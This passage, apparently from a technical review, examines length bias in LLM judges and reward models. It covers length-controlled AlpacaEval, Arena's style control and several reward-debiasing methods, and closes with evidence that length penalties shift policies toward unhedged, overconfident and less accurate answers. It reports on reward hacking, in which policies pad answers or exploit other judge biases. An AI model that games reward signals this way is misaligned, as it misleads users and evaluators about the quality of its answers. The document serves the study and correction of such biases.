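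Like the earlier test with answers copied three times, these results suggest that GPT-4 as a judge did not reward every kind of extra text. They support the formula less strongly, because conditional entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful and the experiments don't test whether the two components are additive. The account also fits some judges better than others. Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4, but the 8-billion-parameter version clearly favoured the tripled answers.

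Hu and colleagues therefore propose comparing answers of similar length. For each instruction in their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to fit bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares the evaluated model's answer with the reference from the same band. Because both answers are real and similar in length, this method doesn't need a regression to estimate what the judge would prefer if the lengths were equal.

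They also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the answers. The table gives the win rates of three kinds of GPT-4 answer, first against AlpacaEval's ordinary references and then against the matched ones.

| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary references | Judge, ordinary references | Length-controlled | People, matched references | Judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
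| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, logical and relevant | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled win rate differs from the human choices by up to 24 points, while their own judge comes within about one point. But the 24-point gap is not a fair measure of error, because people compared the concise answers with ordinary references of different lengths, while the length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate preferences between answers of equal length. Human choices made with length-matched references are a better standard, and against them the gaps shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

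The last of these is still a serious discrepancy. With references of similar length, people preferred the detailed, logical and relevant answers 58.9% of the time, while the length-controlled score put them slightly below the baseline. The regression seems to have removed some real quality from the score. But the length-controlled score estimates how the evaluated answers would compare at the baseline's length, while the human comparison changes the length of the reference, and this difference in method may explain part of the gap.

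AdapAlpaca's own references show a similar problem. The same model wrote all five sets, and their ordinary win rates against AlpacaEval's baseline rose from 20.7% for the shortest set to 71.2% for the 600–800 band, then fell to 67.0% for the longest. The length-controlled rates stayed between 43.8% and 54.3% for the first four sets but dropped to 36.2% for the longest. Worse writing is an unlikely reason for that 18-point drop, since the uncorrected rate fell by only 4 points. A plausible explanation is that almost all answers in the longest set were much longer than the baseline's, so the regression had to extrapolate to a length difference that was rare in the data it was fitted to.

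Matching by length also has problems. A 210-word answer and a 390-word reference fall in the same length band and so count as equally long, and the references in that band average 355 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-4 stretch or compress its reference answers to fit each band could make them worse. If a model writes 900 words on a question that needs 50, it is compared with a reference of similar length, so the comparison does not penalize it for choosing the wrong length.

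Length-matched references can still help separate better answers from longer ones. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization, which made the answers 39% to 45% longer. On AlpacaEval, the win rates of the three model sizes rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points. With matched references, they rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remained. This share is much larger than the 2023 reward gains suggested for WebGPT and RLCD, although a judge's win rate and a learned reward measure different things.

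### Style control on the Arena

A similar regression can correct for length in human votes. The Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression that fits one strength coefficient per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, adds features of the two answers to the same regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

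The β values are the strengths of the models, the f values are the style features of each answer, and each γ is the effect of one feature on the vote. The four features are the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02 before normalization, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The site then ranks the models by β alone.

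Length-Controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for every model, while style control fits one length coefficient for all of them. A shared coefficient makes it harder for one developer to distort the correction with oddly truncated answers. But it also corrects every model by the same rule, even if voters tolerate long answers from a model that uses the space well and dislike them from one that rambles.

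Length had by far the largest coefficient of the four features, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization sets each feature's standard deviation to 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so the formatting coefficients include part of the length effect when length is left out.

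Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length explained only part of GPT-4o mini's drop, since controlling for length alone put it in 8th place, while controlling for formatting alone put it in 11th. A feature with a small coefficient can still affect a model's rank if the model uses it far more than others do.

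The site, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, still uses the method. Its current published description, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, has the same formula and the same four features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a variant that adds the number of emojis and the sentiment of the answer, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source release of the ranking code, includes an example that reproduces the style-controlled leaderboard.

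Style control also appears to be the default on most of Arena's text leaderboards, although the evidence is indirect. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site decided in August 2025 to use the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default for web search, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat. That exception would make little sense unless the style-controlled ranking was the default elsewhere, and the changelog lists no reversal through October 2026. In May 2026 Arena added two further features for votes from conversations that had begun as ordinary chats. One corrects for the advantage an answer gets from appearing on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets from being made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

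Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long the answer takes to load.

### Length bias in recent judges

Most of the judges in these experiments are now old, and newer ones behave differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, measured the verbosity bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation tasks. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini, and 17 of the judges were below 0.005. The paper warns against generalizing from these results because it used only one judging instruction and one fixed way of relating length differences to choices.

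*Judging the Judges* found much larger effects with its edited answers. When one answer had added filler, judges from the Llama family and two others, which the paper calls Pro and Flash, favoured the longer answer, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude leaned toward the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer lacked needed content, every judge chose the longer one in 88% to 100% of cases.

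The results need not conflict. In ordinary pairs of answers, length varies together with many other things that a judge can use, so a weakness for filler may rarely show. Deliberate padding exposes it directly. The padding test is more relevant to a developer who trains a policy against a judge, since training can produce padding that ordinary answers rarely contain. Because judges differ, a correction estimated for one can't simply be transferred to another, and a judge like Claude might need a correction in the opposite direction.

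Length bias in single comparisons doesn't always change how models rank. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers and found that all of them preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal, but the ranking of the evaluated models stayed largely the same. These ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias did not favour particular models. Length bias distorts a ranking mainly when some models consistently write longer answers than others, as a model trained on a length-biased reward is likely to do.

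### The objection that the correction removes content

The main objection to length-controlled scores is that they subtract the effect of everything correlated with length, including useful content. LMSYS concedes this for its own method and gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, but a regression on length cannot separate the effects of length and quality on the vote. Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable in principle because length has a real influence on what people prefer.

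In the example of the 60% win rate, suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 log-odds attributed to length came from facts and explanations that the baseline's answers lacked, and only 0.10 from the judge's bias. A correct adjustment would subtract only the 0.10, leaving log-odds of 0.305, or a win rate of 57.6%. The length-controlled rate of 52.6% would therefore be 5 points too low. The regression could not reveal this error, because both divisions of the 0.30 predict exactly the same choices.

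One reply is that a comparison at equal length is useful even if it doesn't measure overall quality. Anyone can get longer answers from a model by asking for them, so a developer who wants to know which model is more capable has good reason to control for length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe equal length as a simplifying assumption about what the evaluator wants to compare. This argument supports using the length-controlled score, but not the common habit of reading it as quality with the bias removed. A reader who needs a complete answer cares about the content a model actually provides, not what it might have provided in fewer words.

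The closer agreement with the Arena is more direct evidence that the regression did not mostly remove content that people value, since doing so should have made the ranking agree less with their votes. However, this evidence applies to the ranking as a whole. The regression may adjust most models' scores fairly and still be badly wrong about a model whose answers are long for good reason, as the human comparisons by Hu and colleagues suggest the detailed, logical and relevant answers were.

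*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges assessing answers about images often favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. On the original data, where the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than chance. So even if a judge rewards information rather than length, some of the reward that a length correction removes may have been for detail that didn't deserve it. The paper measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. This measure needs trusted labels of which answer is better, but it doesn't penalize a judge for preferring a longer answer when it is better.

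Despite these replies, the objection is right that the regression cannot separate padding from content. An evaluator can report the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled rate and the average answer length together. The ordinary rate counts all of the length effect as quality and the controlled rate counts none of it, so if the regression has estimated the effect correctly and the judge favours long answers, the true figure should lie between the two. If the two rates are close, the objection hardly matters. A model that leads on the ordinary rate but trails on the controlled one needs a closer look, preferably with matched references or with people checking what the extra text adds. Good results on both rates still don't prove that a policy trained on a length-corrected reward has improved, because it may have learned to exploit another feature that the judge favours.

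Deliberately changing the length of answers would settle more than further analysis of existing ones, as it would with preference data. LMSYS announced in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting on the Arena. The site would show some voters an answer edited to give the same content in more or fewer words, so differences in model quality or question difficulty could not explain a difference in the votes. Such edits would be no easier to make here than for preference data.

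## Methods for removing length from a learned reward

A developer with a length-biased reward model can correct its scores, train it differently, add a length term to the policy's loss, or alter the reward model's internal state as it processes an answer. Balancing the preference data also helps in some cases, but this section covers methods that leave the data unchanged. Each method requires deciding how much of the link between length and score is bias, and most start with the assumption that all of it is.

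### Correcting the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every token or character:

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

A linear length penalty assumes that each extra token inflates the reward by the same amount, however long the answer already is. The penalty that Singhal and colleagues added during PPO is also linear, and its slope depends on the recent standard deviation of the reward.

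Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried the subtraction on 33 public reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They set α to 0.001 per character, so an answer lost half a point more than one 500 characters shorter. The average RewardBench score rose by 2.18 points. This α was the best of ten values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and some of the others made the reward models far less accurate.

One value of α can't suit every reward model, because their scores are on different scales. Eurus-RM-7B's scores spread over hundreds of points, so subtracting half a point made no difference, and the rank correlation between length and score stayed at 0.31. For OffsetBias, a reward model trained to resist such biases, the correlation went from −0.04 to −0.30, which means its scores came to favor short answers. When Huang and colleagues standardized each model's scores before subtracting, the average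 gain rose to 2.75 points.

The right α also depends on how much the answers differ in length. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the 184 language models on AlpacaEval. These models' answers differ in length much more than the pairs in RewardBench do, so the same α subtracted more. For one reward model, InternLM2-7B, the rank correlation with the August 2024 Chatbot Arena fell from 0.905 to 0.641.

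Their alternative, post-hoc calibration, estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It treats every score as a deserved reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\mathrm{len}(y))$$

The method takes a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored, with no human labels. It adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the average score of all answers of similar length.

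Suppose a 100-token answer scores 1.4 and a 500-token answer to the same prompt scores 2.1. In the batch, answers of about 100 tokens average 1.0 and those of about 500 average 2.0. Subtracting these averages gives calibrated scores of 0.4 and 0.1, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. A fixed penalty of 0.0025 per token would have the same effect on this pair, since the averages differ by 1.0 over 400 tokens. But if answers of about 900 tokens average 2.1, the bias grows by only 0.1 between 500 and 900 tokens, while the fixed penalty grows by 1.0.

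Averaging over answers of similar length requires a window wide enough to give a stable average but narrow enough not to blur real changes in the bias. Huang and colleagues' preferred version replaces the plain average with locally weighted regression. For each length, it takes the third of the answers closest in length (nine tenths on the small RewardBench set), gives closer answers more weight, fits a straight line and uses it to predict the score. It then reduces the weight of answers far from the fitted curve and repeats the fit. Because each length has its own line, the overall curve can bend. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

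The method assumes that the data are dense enough, that the bias changes gradually with length, and that long answers deserve no higher reward on average than short ones. The last assumption is the doubtful one, and Huang and colleagues note that it fails if, for example, every prompt asks for a concise answer. They let the user multiply the estimated bias by a constant γ before subtracting it, to remove more or less of it.

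On RewardBench, the plain local average raised the score by 2.29 points and the local regression raised it by 2.93. The 3.11-point gain in Huang and colleagues' summary comes from applying the regression after the fixed subtraction. The regression made five of the 33 models worse, by about one point at most. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed subtraction cut it to 0.21.

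Some of the gain on RewardBench probably arises because the benchmark's correct answers tend to be shorter. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in its hardest chat category. The best setting of γ was 1.4, which removes 40% more than the estimated bias and leaves the reward models slightly biased toward short answers.

This problem affects the ranking test less because the test uses the Arena's votes as its standard. Calibration raised Eurus's correlation with the Arena's February 2024 ranking from 0.766 to 0.914, while the fixed subtraction left it unchanged. For InternLM2-7B, calibration slightly lowered the correlation with the August ranking, from 0.905 to 0.882. When applied to GPT-4's judgments, calibration matched the February ranking about as well as the length-controlled win rate did (0.974 against 0.975), and it doesn't require knowing which model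 wrote which answer.

Calibration has another weakness when the batch mixes different prompts. Suppose an easy question gets answers of 100 and 200 tokens that score 3.0 and 3.5, and a hard question gets answers of 500 and 600 tokens that score 1.0 and 1.5. On each question, the answer that is 100 tokens longer scores half a point more. But the best-fitting line through all four answers falls by 0.44 points per 100 tokens, so subtracting it increases the longer answer's lead on each question from 0.5 to 0.94 points. *One Bias After Another* reports a related mismatch in practice. Calibration nearly removed the correlation between length and reward across prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt.

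### Changing how the reward model is trained

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed ODIN, which puts two output layers, called heads, on the same language model and trains them jointly on the preference pairs. One head learns a score that correlates with length, and the other learns a score that doesn't. The policy then trains only on the second score, in the hope that the first has captured the bias. According to Huang and colleagues, ODIN reduces the second score's correlation with length to zero. Shen and colleagues had earlier used a similar method, with a separate small model to capture the effect of length.

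ODIN measures the dependence of a score on length with the Pearson correlation, which captures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A score that rises with length up to 100 tokens and then falls can have a Pearson correlation of zero with length and still depend heavily on it.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* addresses this by learning the shape of the bias. Its first stage trains an ordinary reward model and lets the bias develop. In the second, a small neural network f receives only the length of each answer and learns to produce a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. The third stage trains the reward model again, on a loss with two parts:

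$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(\mathrm{len}(y))\big)\big|$$

y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one and ρ the Pearson correlation over a batch. The first part keeps the scores consistent with the raters' choices, and the second reduces their correlation with what f predicts from length. Because the bias changes as the reward model improves, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The method can handle nonlinear effects of length even though it uses the Pearson correlation, because f can be any curve.

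In the published example, the curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. Subtracting a fixed amount per token, set to match the first 100 tokens, would penalize every longer answer too much. The preference data consisted of fairly short assistant replies, so the curve may have a different shape on other data.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs for reward models built on two open language models. It separates pairs in which raters preferred the longer response (58% of the total) from those in which they preferred the shorter one.

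| Method | Qwen 7B, longer preferred | Qwen 7B, shorter preferred | Gemma 9B, longer preferred | Gemma 9B, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed subtraction | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy changed little, staying between 69.8% and 70.5% for Qwen and between 66.4% and 67.8% for Gemma. With the fitted curve, gains in correct choices in one group mostly offset losses in the other. This is the expected result of removing a shortcut that was right more often than not, but it could also come from discarding some of the reasons raters preferred the longer responses.

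The trained policies give better evidence. The researchers relabelled 8,000 preference pairs with each reward model and trained policies on them by direct preference optimization. Compared with no correction, the fitted curve cut the Qwen policy's average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its ordinary win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, from 61.7% to 67.3%. For Gemma, the average answer shrank from 267 tokens to 189 and the win rate rose from 59.8% to 61.6%. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain these gains, because the answers got shorter. The case for the fitted curve over ODIN is somewhat weaker, because the researchers who proposed the curve ran ODIN themselves.

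A reward model could reduce a correlation penalty while staying just as biased between two answers to the same prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a pair, the model could lower all its scores on prompts that attract long answers, which would reduce the correlation across a batch. Each pair in the table shares a prompt, so the more even accuracies suggest that the fitted curve did more than shift scores between prompts.

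In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a reward counterfactually invariant to length if it would stay the same when the response was made longer or shorter and everything that length doesn't influence was held fixed. Training for this directly would require the same response at several lengths, which is hard to produce. They therefore enforce a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of length.

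Their method sorts the responses into bins by length and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big)$$

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. With suitable comparison functions, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it also detects differences in spread and shape that a correlation would miss. The penalty does not assume a particular curve relating reward to length. Wang and colleagues report that it reduces length bias as well as sycophancy, reliance on irrelevant concepts and demographic discrimination.

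Independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't guarantee it, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the long answers in the data are one point worse in content but receive a one-point bonus for their length. Their rewards then match those of the short answers, so the penalty doesn't correct the bonus. Conversely, if long answers really are better on average, enforcing independence keeps the reward from reflecting that difference.

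A second version of the method reduces the second risk by comparing the bins separately for preferred and rejected responses. Suppose raters prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, and every preferred response scores +1 and every rejected one −1. Long responses then average 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and short ones −0.2. The first version penalizes this difference, but the second doesn't, because reward doesn't vary with length within either group. The second version allows reward to correlate with length as much as the raters' choices imply, so it also keeps any length bias in those choices.

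### A length term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization uses β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as its reward, so there is no separate score to correct. This quantity measures how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model. It is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can increase it.

Park and colleagues added a length term to the loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Such a term follows from the KL-penalized objective if the trainer replaces the reward R with R − α len(y). The best policy is then proportional to π_ref exp((R − α len(y))/β), and solving for R gives

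$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y) + c(x)$$

The constant c(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha\big(\mathrm{len}(y_w)-\mathrm{len}(y_l)\big)\right)$$

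The length term has a plus sign because it assigns part of each preference to length, leaving the policy to account only for the rest. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero. With α = 0.005 and a preferred response that is 200 tokens longer, the formula therefore predicts the rater's choice with 73% probability, and the pair has a weight of 0.27 in the policy update. If the preferred response is 200 tokens shorter, the prediction is 27% and the weight is 0.73. Without the length term, both weights would be 0.5. The pair with the shorter preferred response therefore starts with almost three times as much influence as the other.

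The method needs no reward model and no extra training run. But it assumes that raters give every extra token the same credit, and an α that is too large will teach the policy to cut useful material. Huang and colleagues mention two alternatives that don't use α. SimPO divides the policy's log-probability by the length of the response, and a method by Lu and colleagues computes the implicit reward from equal numbers of tokens in the two responses.

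### Editing the reward model's internal state

The internal state that a reward model turns into a score is a long list of numbers, h. If length affects that state in a consistent way, a developer can remove the effect before the score is computed. *One Bias After Another* does this with null-space projection. The researchers fed the reward model concise and verbose correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, averaged the internal states of each group, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is the direction p. For each new answer, they then remove the part of h that lies along p:

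$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component. To remove several biases, the method makes their directions perpendicular to each other and subtracts each component in turn.

If the final layer is linear, so that r = wᵀh + b, the score changes by −α(pᵀh)(wᵀp). Suppose α = 1 and pᵀh is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. If wᵀp is 0.5, verbosity was raising the score, and the verbose answer loses one point relative to the concise one. If wᵀp is −0.5, verbosity was lowering the score, and the verbose answer gains one point. The same operation therefore corrects a preference for either long or short answers, whereas a fixed subtraction strengthens a preference for short ones.

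The newer reward models scored correct mathematics answers lower when the answers were verbose. For the AllenAI model, the projection reduced the gap in accuracy between concise and verbose correct answers from 25.0 points to 6.4, and for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork from 13.9 to 3.1. Skywork's Llama version improved less, from 7.5 to 5.5. DeBERTa had been more accurate on verbose answers. The projection almost eliminated that gap, but DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the level of chance.

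Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers treat losses of less than five points as acceptable, which is lenient, since about five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. They also had each reward model pick one of 64 solutions to each held-out mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

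Removing one direction doesn't always remove all the information about length. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise answers using the reward model's internal state, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the second classifier scored 0.51 for the AllenAI model but 0.77 for Skywork's smallest Qwen version, which still contained much of the information about length. A direction found on one kind of text may also not work on another. For open-ended instructions, the researchers built new directions from the longest and shortest of 64 sampled answers. Those groups can differ in content as well as length, which weakens the method's main advantage.

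Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons, the single numbers that a model computes in each of its layers. They ran 500 examples from RewardBench through a reward model and measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with the length of the answer. They did the same for four other features: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. When the model scores a new answer, the method takes the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and sets each to its median value, so those neurons can't make two answers' scores differ.

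Most of the selected neurons were in early layers. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the bias, but a neuron that varies with length may also carry information about content. Later layers might also recover the length from neurons that the method did not select.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their neuron intervention avoids a trade-off. With FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama, fixed subtraction raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on RewardBench pairs in which the better answer was shorter, but lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs in which the better answer was longer. The neuron intervention raised both figures, but only by about 0.1 points each. The tuning procedure had selected only about 1,900 of this model's 2.2 million neurons, so the intervention may have avoided lowering accuracy largely because it changed the model very little.

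### Linearity, retraining and over-penalized answers

The methods differ in what they assume about the bias, what a developer must retrain, and how easily they overcorrect and favor short answers.

| Method | Is the bias assumed linear? | Is retraining needed? | Risk of over-penalizing long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction | Yes, in length | No | High if α doesn't suit the scores and lengths |
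| Post-hoc calibration | Only locally | No | Present where long answers deserve more |
| ODIN | Yes, in length | Reward model | Present where long answers deserve more |
| Fitted bias curve | No | Reward model and a small network | Present where long answers deserve more |
| Causal regularization | No | Reward model | Lower if preferred and rejected responses are compared separately |
| Length term in preference optimization | Yes, in length | Only the planned policy training | High if α is too large |
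| Null-space projection | Yes, in the internal state | No, but it needs contrasting answers | Low if the contrasting answers are equally good |
| Neuron intervention | No | No, but it needs tuning | Low in tests, where its effect was small |

Shinoda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of over-penalizing. On RM-Bench, the uncorrected FsfairX ranked the better answer higher 88.4% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style and 49.8% when the worse answer did. Calibration by local regression reversed the preference for elaborate style, changing the figures to 59.6% and 80.1%. Fixed subtraction with α = 0.001 changed them only to 82.4% and 59.6%. Calibration left another reward model, GRM, almost balanced, at 69.5% and 67.0%, so the method doesn't always overcorrect.

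They also trained two policies with each of these two reward models. In all four combinations, fixed subtraction gave the highest length-controlled win rate, 2.8 to 7.0 points above the uncorrected reward, but lowered the ordinary win rate by 2.9 to 7.3 points. The two rates move in opposite directions like this when a correction removes both padding and content. In one case the correction clearly did more than undo the effect of training on length. The Llama policy trained with GRM wrote answers averaging 1,571 characters, compared with 1,968 before any preference training. Its score on the conversation tasks of MT-Bench also fell slightly, from 7.34 to 7.29.

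With the neuron intervention, answers stayed within about 2% of their uncorrected length. The ordinary win rate rose in three of the four combinations and the length-controlled win rate rose in all four, though always by less than with fixed subtraction.

Small differences between methods in such experiments deserve little weight. Huang and colleagues trained the same two language models with FsfairX and found that calibration beat fixed subtraction by 1.4 and 2.1 points on the length-controlled win rate. In Shinoda and colleagues' runs, fixed subtraction won by 0.9 and 0.4 points. Both groups found that either correction beat the uncorrected reward by several points on this measure, and that result is much more reliable than the ranking of the two methods. But a win rate that adjusts for length favors methods that shorten answers.

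Two methods can correct the same reward model in opposite directions. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench2, the AllenAI model's scores rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.37, so post-hoc calibration would subtract more from long answers. On equally correct mathematics solutions, the same model gives lower scores to more verbose ones, so null-space projection raises the scores of long answers, and the correlation on RewardBench2 rises to 0.44. The projection has therefore made the bias worse if the goal is zero correlation with length, while calibration would make it worse if the goal is equal rewards for equally correct answers. A developer can't tell from the correlation alone which correction the reward model needs.

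## Why removing length can shift the bias to other features

A length correction can remove length bias and still change other features of the answers, because a policy that writes fewer words has to drop particular words. Suppose two answers make the same claim, but one adds a 20-token hedge explaining why the claim may be wrong. The policy is initially equally likely to write either answer, and the reward model scores them equally. A penalty of 0.04 per token lowers the hedged answer's score by 0.8 relative to the other answer's. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the unhedged answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2, so its share rises from 50% to 69%. The policy now sounds more certain, although its knowledge hasn't changed and the penalty depends only on length.

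A more accurate length penalty would not prevent the bias from shifting to other features. Two answers, one with a 20-token hedge, may score equally only because the reward model adds 0.8 for the hedge's length and subtracts 0.8 for its doubtful tone. A penalty that removes exactly the length bias would then leave the hedged answer 0.8 lower because of its tone.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting for one feature shifts optimization pressure onto other features that correlate with it. There is some evidence that reward models have the biases this requires. In tests by Leng and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated a higher numerical confidence. *One Bias After Another* reports that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in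 high-quality reward models, but it shares authors with Lamparth's paper, so it isn't independent support.

### Fixed data and the policy's own responses

Developers usually estimate and check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The basic correction in their analysis fits the learned reward as closely as possible by a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence, and then subtracts the length part:

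$$M(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_{\text{len}}\,\phi_{\text{len}}$$

Here φ_len is the length of the answer and g_len is its fitted weight. On the same data, the corrected reward has a length weight of exactly zero and the weights of the other features are unchanged, so a check on that data will always succeed.

A policy trained on the corrected reward may write responses quite different from the audit data, and the reward may depend on length differently on those responses. Park and colleagues saw this in direct preference optimization, as Lamparth and colleagues recount. The policy's implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Even with a length term in the loss, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in that reward on the policy's responses in 11 of 12 settings.

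Other features change because they accompany length in the responses that the policy starts from. Suppose that the features of the reference model's responses follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. If a correction removes a length weight of a, the optimized policy's average for another feature changes by

$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

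where ρ is that feature's correlation with length. With a = 1, β = 1 and ρ = 0.5 for hedging, the policy hedges half a standard deviation less than it would have under the uncorrected reward. The same formula applies to quality, so if the longer responses tend to be better, removing the reward for length also lowers quality.

### Shorter answers and stated confidence

To test for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork's Llama reward model minus 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token. They trained four policies at each penalty strength, using different random seeds, for 600 steps each. Answers were limited to 256 tokens.

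They then gave the policies 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices. For each TriviaQA question, the policy gave an answer and the probability that the answer was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

| | Before training | No penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
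| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Length was measured on a separate set of ordinary prompts.

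Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes seen with it. Under the weaker penalty, those changes were at most borderline statistically significant. Under the stronger penalty they were significant, but the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per policy, most of that width must come from differences between the four seeds.

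The policies became more overconfident, mainly because they gave more wrong answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04.

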